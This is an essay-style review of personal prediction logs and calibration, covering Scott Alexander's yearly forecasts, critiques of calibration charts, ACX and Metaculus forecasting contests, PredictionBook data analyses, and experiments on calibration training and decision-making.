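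Some readers think he gave in too easily. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued that people lean one way when they choose a wording, even if they feel evenly split, so someone whose 50% predictions come true 30% or 70% of the time has learned something about that lean. This would work if Alexander followed a rule, such as always naming the outcome he hoped for, but he doesn't seem to have had one. Even with a rule, a calibrated forecaster would see two or fewer of nine 50% predictions come true about 9% of the time.

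The critics are right about the chart, but the forecasts still have value, because a 50% forecast can be very informative when compared with somebody else's number. Another commenter pointed out that an uninformed guess gives any one team a 1 in 32 chance of winning the Super Bowl, so 50% would be a bold claim. *2020 Predictions* (2020), a post by a reader who put his own probabilities on Alexander's questions, makes the same case for having a second set of forecasts. Two people can then compare Brier scores, which don't depend on the wording, and if one says 50% and the other 10%, one of them will score better whatever happens.

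The difficulty persists just above 50%. A forecaster needs about a hundred predictions in the 60% bin before the gap between 60% and 50% reaches two standard errors, and Alexander made 59 in the three years.

### Drawing a chart from small bins

SquirrelInHell, a blogger who had written a prediction-tracking app, used Alexander's 2016 results to criticize binned calibration charts. The blogger argued that bins push people into round numbers, and that each bin needs plenty of predictions, so a beginner with six outcomes gets a useless graph. Another objection was that a point based on 3 predictions looks the same as one based on 21.

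The proposed replacement uses two running totals instead of bins. Each prediction that comes true adds $1/p$ to the success total, and each one that fails adds $1/(1-p)$ to the failure total, where $p$ is the stated probability and is above 50%. If the forecaster is calibrated, a prediction at 80% has an 80% chance of adding 1.25 to the success total and a 20% chance of adding 5 to the failure total, so on average it adds 1 to each. Both totals should therefore end up near the number of predictions. The chart plots them as curves that climb from left to right as the probabilities rise, and a gap between the curves is a sign of miscalibration.

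Alexander's 78 predictions from 2020 give a success total of 70 and a failure total of 110. More of his predictions failed than his stated probabilities implied, as the binned chart also showed. The new chart also indicates how much data there is, because its curves stay low until there are enough predictions to support a conclusion.

This way of plotting results can also distort them, because a few confident predictions can dominate the right-hand side. A single miss at 90% adds 10 to the failure total, and a miss at 99% adds 100. When a LessWrong commenter plotted Alexander's 2016 results this way, the gap looked worst at 90% and above, where Alexander had missed only one prediction out of 29. The commenter didn't believe Alexander had a serious problem there.

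Others in that discussion preferred to keep the bins and add error bars, which seems the better fix for most people. With 16 predictions at 70%, a calibrated forecaster's result will usually land between 47% and 93%. Error bars on the 2016 chart would have shown that 81% was within that range. A reader later reported that the app for SquirrelInHell's chart had stopped working, with a message that it expired on 1 January 2019, and that its source code wasn't available.

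### Easy questions and real skill

Bad forecasts can still produce a good calibration chart. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten imagined someone who gives 70% to each of three claims: aliens will not invade next year, the last-placed team in the German football league will not win it, and Bitcoin will pass $10 million. Two of the three come true, which is close to 70%, but all three probabilities are absurd.

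Alexander reduced this problem in his 2018 list. According to the excerpt carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), he dropped questions on which he entered the same number every year, such as a 99% chance of no coup in the United States, and tried to keep only things he was unsure about. A reader defended him by saying that people can game calibration only if they want to show off, and Alexander was competing with himself. That addresses cheating but not honest mistakes, because someone can sincerely assign 75% to both near-certainties and coin flips and never find out from the chart.

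Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who used to bet and set odds for a living, has made this criticism most forcefully. Each year he went through Alexander's list and wrote down whether he would buy, sell or hold at Alexander's probabilities, then graded both of them once the results were known. In *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, he calls calibration important but "a small part of making good predictions". He argues that people can't use a score to judge how well they are doing on questions they wrote themselves, because they could have written easier ones, so he looks at the reasoning instead.

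Alexander gave a 90% chance that the Dow Jones index would end 2021 above 35,000 and a 70% chance that it would end above 37,500. It ended around 36,500. On a calibration chart, these forecasts count as one hit at 90% and one miss at 70%, and neither result by itself suggests poor calibration. Mowshowitz thought both probabilities were wildly optimistic when Alexander made the forecasts, and he still thought so after the first came true.

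He criticized his own forecasts most harshly. He had raised the chance of a new Covid variant causing more than a quarter of cases from Alexander's 50% to 60%, and the chance of fewer than 10,000 American cases a day in December from 30% to 70%. Together, those forecasts imply at least a 30% chance that a new variant would spread widely while cases stayed very low. The Delta and Omicron variants then made most of his Covid forecasts fail together, which he called "a correlated disaster". He could have caught the conflict in April by comparing the two forecasts. A calibration chart would not have shown it, because the forecasts would have been in separate bins.

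Grading the reasoning also has a weakness, because what the grader knows, or thinks he knows, about the outcome can affect his judgment. Early in 2022, Mowshowitz reviewed the 15% chance he had given to a major flare-up between Russia and Ukraine in 2021. He was reasonably happy with it and still didn't expect any actual fighting. Russia invaded within weeks. The 15% may have been a good forecast for 2021, but he would surely have judged it differently if he had written the review in March.

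Alexander made a similar point in reply to an earlier round of criticism. He agreed with much of it, but couldn't tell whether Mowshowitz had shown him his errors or hindsight had brought their views closer together. He also defended calibration as one of the few checks that work where there is no market. Most people can accept the market's price on an election, but he cared most about forecasts nobody was trading, such as whether the coronavirus would become a pandemic or whether he would be happier if he quit his job. This seems right. A calibration chart can show that someone's probabilities are badly off, but a good chart doesn't prove skill.

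Other people have included more than calibration in their yearly scorecards. *My Predictions for 2018 and a Template for Yours*, a post from New Year 2018, includes its writer's graded predictions for 2017 and a blank form for readers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, graded his forecasts about AI progress that same week. His *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have received for assigning 50% to every forecast. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend. He did worse when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a feeling that some part of the field was "hot". This breakdown is more useful than the overall score for improving the next year's forecasts.

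### From one scorecard to a contest

If people forecast the same questions, nobody gains by choosing easy ones. Readers had started doing this informally with Alexander's lists. In *Scott Alexander 2021 predictions* (2021), one reader describes making her own forecasts before looking at his. She gave President Biden a 73% chance of ending the year with approval above 50%, then moved to 75% after seeing that Alexander had said 80%. Biden's approval did not end the year above 50%. LessWrong user Simon M then scored the 2021 forecasts of Alexander, Mowshowitz and several prediction markets. The markets beat both men. Mowshowitz beat Alexander, but he had the advantage of seeing Alexander's numbers first and choosing which to change.

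In the introduction to *Five More Years* (2018), Alexander wrote that his yearly prediction posts were reaching the limit of their usefulness, since little changes from one year to the next and most of what does change is hard to put into a checkable prediction. For 2022 he opened the exercise to readers. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports that 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions in a contest that Sam Marks and Eric Neyman helped run. The winner was a data scientist in Amazon's forecasting division.

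The next contest drew about 3,300 people, who answered fifty questions in January 2023 and could spend no more than five minutes on each. Alexander then released all their answers, and 460 people used them to make a second, better-researched set. Neyman graded everything with Metaculus's scoring function. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) compares the entrants with several outside forecasts:

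| Forecast | Percentile among entrants |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) | 70th |
| Top scorers from 2022 who entered again, on average | 88th |
| Manifold, a play-money prediction market | 89th |
| Average of all entrants' forecasts | 95th |
| Samotsvety, a well-known forecasting team | 98th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |

Averaging helps because people's mistakes partly cancel out. The typical superforecaster beat 70% of entrants. The average of all entrants' answers scored at the 95th percentile, and the average of the 56 superforecasters' answers did better still. Surprisingly, Manifold's markets did worse than the median answer of 150 randomly chosen entrants, even though a typical market had about 150 traders. Alexander suggested that somebody double-check this result.

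He used the returning winners to separate luck from skill. Five of the top fifteen from 2022 entered again, and on average they dropped from the top 3% to about the top 12%. He concluded that most winners have skill at around the 90th percentile and owe the rest of their ranking to luck. Five volunteers are a small sample, but luck would produce a drop like that. Bitcoin, for example, rose from around $16,500 at the start of 2023 to $43,000 at the end. The better forecasters were less likely than the worse ones to expect it to finish above $30,000, so they lost ground on that question even though their forecasts were sensible.

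Alexander came 400th in the contest, in the 88th percentile. His calibration charts could not show how he ranked against other forecasters, because they compared his results only with his own stated probabilities. But the contest had no questions about his friends, his job or his exercise routine, where he had argued that calibration was most useful.

Metaculus has hosted the contest since the 2024 edition. Peter Wildeford, who leads research organisations and writes about forecasting, came first of 2,975 participants in the 2025 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). He had also come 20th in the 2022 contest and 12th in the better-researched half of the 2023 one, and three high finishes are much better evidence of skill than one win.

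Two AI systems also finished in the top 0.4% in 2025, with GreeneiBot2 in 9th place and metac-o1+asknews in 11th. These were the best of many bots, so luck will have helped them, as it helps the top humans. But metac-o1+asknews, judging by its name, apparently ran on o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus synthesis, ranks bots ahead of the general public and behind professional forecasters. Alexander mentioned research suggesting that bots would overtake humans in late 2026.

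The 2026 contest has a prize pool of $10,000, according to Entropic Thoughts (2026), the blog of one entrant. He also reviewed his 2025 answers. One question was whether American deportations would at least double in a year, and he based his answer on an estimate that a bureaucracy doubles its output about one time in thirteen. Next year he can check that estimate against more cases, which he couldn't do if he had recorded only a probability.

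## Does keeping a log improve calibration or decisions?

The PredictionBook users who logged the most predictions had the best scores, according to a 2021 analysis by Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities. He used 47,548 predictions he had extracted, which 1,846 users had made on 14,033 questions. The 76 users with more than 100 predictions each made 68% of the predictions, while 615 users made only one.

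| Predictions made | Users | Average Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 0.130 | 47.8% |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 0.133 | 38.8% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 31.2% |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 0.138 | 22.2% |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 0.138 | 11.2% |
| Over 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 5.6% |

The expected score depends only on how bold the forecasts are, and is lower for bolder forecasts. This column hardly varies, so newcomers were about as bold as heavy users but were right less often. Users with one prediction would have scored slightly better by saying 41% every time, which was roughly how often events happened on questions answered by the least active users.

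Dillon's overconfidence measure, which he took from Metaculus, is the share of the distance to 50% that a group's forecasts would have to move to get the best possible Brier score:

$$\text{overconfidence} = 1 - \frac{\sum (p_i - 0.5)(o_i - 0.5)}{\sum (p_i - 0.5)^2}$$

If someone makes ten forecasts of 90% and seven of the events happen, the formula gives 50%, because the forecasts should have been 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%. A result of 100% means the forecaster should have given every event a 50% chance.

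Overconfidence explains only about a quarter of the gap between light and heavy users' scores. When Dillon moved each group's forecasts by the amount in the last column, the one-prediction users' score improved from 0.245 to 0.220, and the heaviest users' score from 0.153 to 0.152. The remaining gap means that the heavy users either knew more about their questions or chose questions that suited them better.

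The table also compares different people, so it can't show that anyone improved. If bad forecasters find their scores discouraging and leave, as Yudkowsky feared they would, heavy users will have better scores than light users even when nobody learns anything.

### Comparing the same users over time

Dillon therefore compared the first 50 and last 50 predictions of users who had made more than 100. Their average Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.153 to 0.156, and their overconfidence rose from 7.0% to 7.9%. But their later questions may have been harder. On the same two sets of questions, the average Brier score for all users worsened more, from 0.147 to 0.156, so the frequent users went from slightly worse than the average to level with it. Overconfidence among all users also rose more, from 9.5% to 13.4%.

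This is some evidence of improvement, but different people may have answered the earlier and later questions. If the later group included more weak forecasters, frequent users would have caught up with the others without learning anything. The frequent users also gained only 0.006 on the others, which is small given that the standard error of an average Brier score is probably around 0.003 with about 3,800 predictions in each set.

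The test could also miss real learning. Many frequent users had probably practised elsewhere before joining. Predictions took about 11 months to resolve on average, so many of a user's first 50 would still have been open when they made their last 50. The blogger niplav suggested counting resolved predictions instead, since people learn little from a forecast before they know the outcome. Niplav estimated that it took about 100 resolved predictions to become a decent forecaster.

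A reviewer had the opposite worry, that users might do most of their learning in their first ten predictions. Dillon checked users with at least 50 predictions and found that their average improved from 0.159 on the first ten to 0.153 on the next forty. The average for all users on the same questions improved from 0.145 to 0.142. The first group's extra gain of 0.003 is tiny, and Dillon warned that trying several comparisons makes it easier to find a favourable one by chance.

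### Expecting too much to happen

Dillon found that users at every level of activity overestimated the probability of events on questions more than a year from resolution. They did so across most of the probability scale, including the low end. He suspected that they neglected base rates, since most entries were about whether a specific event would happen, and most such events don't. Metaculus's community forecasts had the same problem at longer ranges.

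He used half the data from users with at least 25 forecasts to fit a correction for each time range, then tested the corrections on the other half. They turn a forecast of 60% into 55% if the question resolves within a year, 44% if it resolves in one to three years, and 41% if it takes more than five. The long-range corrections didn't work very well on the second half, and they can give impossible probabilities for unlikely events, such as turning a 10% forecast for two years ahead into −1.5%.

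PredictionBook's folded chart could hide this error, because it combines the two ends of the scale and their misses cancel out. Anyone looking for it in their own log needs an unfolded chart.

Oddly, long-range forecasts on PredictionBook still had better Brier scores than short-range ones. Dillon's averages were 0.162 for forecasts that resolved within a year and 0.140 for those that took more than five years. niplav had found the same pattern earlier and attributed it to the questions, since people seem to ask easier ones about the distant future, such as whether something drastic will happen by 2030. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate.

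Another forecaster, Nuño Sempere, pointed out a serious flaw in the first version of niplav's analysis. niplav had grouped forecasts by time range and then correlated the groups' average scores with their ranges. Averaging discards most of the variation between forecasts and can make a weak pattern look strong. With only two groups, any difference produces a perfect correlation. Without the grouping, longer-range forecasts did slightly worse on Metaculus, reversing the original pattern. The pattern remained on PredictionBook, but with a correlation of only about −0.02. niplav accepted the criticism and rewrote the analysis.

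### What experiments on training have found

Experiments can separate learning from selection, though most test something rather different from keeping a log. Researchers usually ask general-knowledge questions, which they can mark immediately, and give either outcome feedback or performance feedback. With outcome feedback, people learn whether each answer was right. Performance feedback compares their confidence with how often they were right, as a calibration chart does. People who keep a log get outcome feedback whenever they resolve a prediction, and performance feedback when they look at the chart.

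The evidence for performance feedback is stronger. In the classic study, *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each session. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, also found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence.

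A much larger test, Martin and Mandel's *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (2025), found no benefit. Participants judged which of two cities had more inhabitants and stated how confident they were. One group learned whether each answer was right. Another also received a score for each answer and, after each block of questions, a summary of its over- or underconfidence. Neither group's calibration improved in either of two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants. The second group's feedback was close to Fatebook's and arrived much faster.

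Even when training seems to work, people may only have learned to be less confident. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course taught the analysts to check a stated confidence, such as 80%, by choosing between two imaginary bets. One pays $1,000 if their answer is right, and the other gives them an 80% chance of winning $1,000 on the spin of a wheel. Analysts who prefer the wheel should lower their stated confidence.

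The analysts had been overconfident when they gave ranges for city populations, and they were much better calibrated after the course. On true-or-false questions they had been underconfident, and they were even more underconfident after the course. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. The study had no control group, but a general drop in confidence explains these results better than a new ability to judge when one is right. It would also explain why a single round of feedback produced most of the improvement in 1980.

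*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a similar result from a November 2026 experiment using a different method. In it, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They first judged 100 pictures and saw the correct answer after each. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. Next they practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and showed its prediction after each picture. Finally, they judged new pictures without help.

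In the final test, calibration improved only among participants who had seen a version of the AI whose probabilities were too cautious for its accuracy. Their average calibration error, the first term in the Brier formula, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. Participants who had seen plain yes-or-no answers, or probabilities that matched the AI's high accuracy, didn't improve. The group that improved had become less extreme in its estimates, but it was no better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. People who keep a log might also learn this way from seeing more cautious people's forecasts, which PredictionBook displayed by default, but the experiment didn't test that.

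### Training people to forecast real events

Quiz questions are a poor substitute for forecasts about the future. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, describes a study closer to a real log, in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging training in the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The analysis matched students with similar characteristics, which gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

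The Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that Gwern joined, assigned training at random. Mellers et al. found that training, teamwork and "tracking" improved both calibration and discrimination. Tracking here means putting the best forecasters together in elite teams, not keeping records. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported in *Developing expert political judgment* that training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with the control group over the four years of the tournament. An untrained forecaster's score of 0.200 would fall to between 0.178 and 0.188.

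This is the best evidence that a short intervention can improve real forecasts, but it isn't evidence for logging. Trained and untrained forecasters both entered probabilities all season and received scores, so both groups effectively kept a prediction log. The 6 to 11% improvement came from the lesson, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates, extrapolating trends, and common errors such as overconfidence.

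A newer analysis of the same tournament makes even that gain less certain. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who were new in the second, third or fourth season, using a language model to score their written explanations. Trained forecasters used more statistical reasoning and more facts, as they had been taught, but the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. The margin of error for groups of this size is about plus or minus 0.2 standard deviations, so a small benefit remains possible. The sample also leaves out the first season and is much smaller than the whole tournament. Still, the trained forecasters adopted better methods without clearly becoming more accurate, so people who seem to think more carefully after keeping a log may not be forecasting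 any better.

A log also gives feedback far more slowly than a training exercise. In *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a staff member at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy notes that people can practise on hundreds of quiz questions in a few hours, and may find they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure. A gap that large reaches two standard errors only after about 40 resolved predictions at 80%. Scott Alexander made about 20 a year at that level, so his yearly lists would have needed two years to reveal such a gap. However, his log would have tested him on the subjects he cared about, and the 1980 experiments give little reason to assume that quiz skill transfers to them.

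### Using forecasts to make decisions

Raymond Arnold, who works on the team that runs LessWrong, argues that people often log events that are easy to check when they should start with whatever would change their plans. He tries to have at least two plans he believes in, asks what he would expect to see in a year if one of them clearly succeeded, and puts a probability on seeing it. If the probability is disappointingly low, he changes the plan and forecasts again. When success is hard to measure, he forecasts whether he will later think the decision was clearly right, and counts "probably" as a no.

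Ten days before running a workshop on planning, Arnold and a colleague each wrote down some forecasts. The colleague forecast whether participants would use the techniques afterwards. The answer wouldn't have changed what Arnold did next, because he expected a first attempt to have problems anyway. Arnold forecast whether the project's backers would think it was worth paying for, because if they didn't, he would have to find money elsewhere.

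His evidence that this works comes from his own experience. Months earlier he had given most of his planning techniques a fairly low chance of still being in use, but he later reported using nearly all of them within about a week. This supports the usefulness of the techniques but not the accuracy of his forecasts. He likes Fatebook enough to have donated $1,000 to its developers. But he has written that most of the short-term benefit comes from working out what would change a decision, and that turning the answer into something Fatebook can score helps only in the longer run. If so, people can get much of the benefit without keeping a log.

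Teams use forecasts partly to tell each other what they expect. One of Fatebook's developers describes colleagues sharing probabilities in Slack about deadlines, hiring and whether a new feature will attract 500 users. When someone lowers their estimate that a blog post will be ready by Friday, the others learn that it is running late without asking. If two people disagree about whether the team will hire a candidate, they can discuss it before making an offer. The same developer wrote a script that asks him how likely a reviewer is to accept his code without major changes before he submits it. If his answer is below about 75%, he spends more time on the code. These are sensible uses, but the account comes from someone promoting the product and includes no measure of whether the team hired better people or finished sooner.

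Researchers can also forecast their own experiments, which stops them from deciding afterwards that the result was obvious. One AI alignment team in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had used PredictionBook for this and found it clunky enough to delay a write-up of how the predictions had turned out. When Fatebook appeared, the team leader added it to the group's Slack. He particularly liked that it could hide other people's forecasts, and he looked forward to measuring the results over time, but his comment did not report any. niplav logged predictions about whether the earlier findings would hold up on a fuller set of Metaculus data, and random guesses would have scored better. This is useful feedback for a researcher, although it comes from a single small set of predictions.

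Long decisions need more than one entry. In *Grading your own predictions*, a developer describes adding a note and an updated confidence whenever something happens, because most of the useful information on an eight-month decision arrives in the middle. Without dated notes, every event along the way later looks like either an obvious warning or something that never mattered. The developer reviews the decision again some months after it resolves, when first feelings about it have faded.

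### Is it worth the time?

Many people who try logging evidently decide that it isn't worth the effort. About 63% of the PredictionBook users in Dillon's data made fewer than five predictions. Some may have moved to a spreadsheet, but most probably didn't. When Fatebook launched, one LessWrong reader asked what practical purpose such sites had and whether people did anything with their results. Even Gwern, who kept going, found that some entries took considerable research.

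One reader who took up Arnold's method gave himself a 20% chance of using forecasts fluently in his work two months later, and a 25% chance of regularly making predictions that helped with his long-term goals. When asked a year and a half later, he said he had dropped the habit after some changes in his life. He had mostly enjoyed the numbers for their own sake, which kept him going only for a while. He still suspected that explicit forecasts could help, but he already did a lot of careful thinking and wasn't sure that adding probabilities would be worth the extra effort.

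A better-calibrated probability has practical value only when it changes what someone does. In an invented example based on the developer's code reviews, an extra hour of polishing prevents a rejection that would take up four hours. Polishing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of acceptance is below 75%. If he says 80% when the true figure is 65%, he skips the polishing and loses 24 minutes on average. If he says 95% when the true figure is 85%, he is also overconfident, but skipping is still the right choice, so the error loses him no time.

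If each entry takes a minute to write and resolve, the log is worth keeping when it corrects at least one such decision in 24. This is plausible for a programmer who submits code every day and gets an answer within the week. Someone who makes a few large decisions a year could gain far more from each correction, but may need a decade of outcomes to learn which way to correct.
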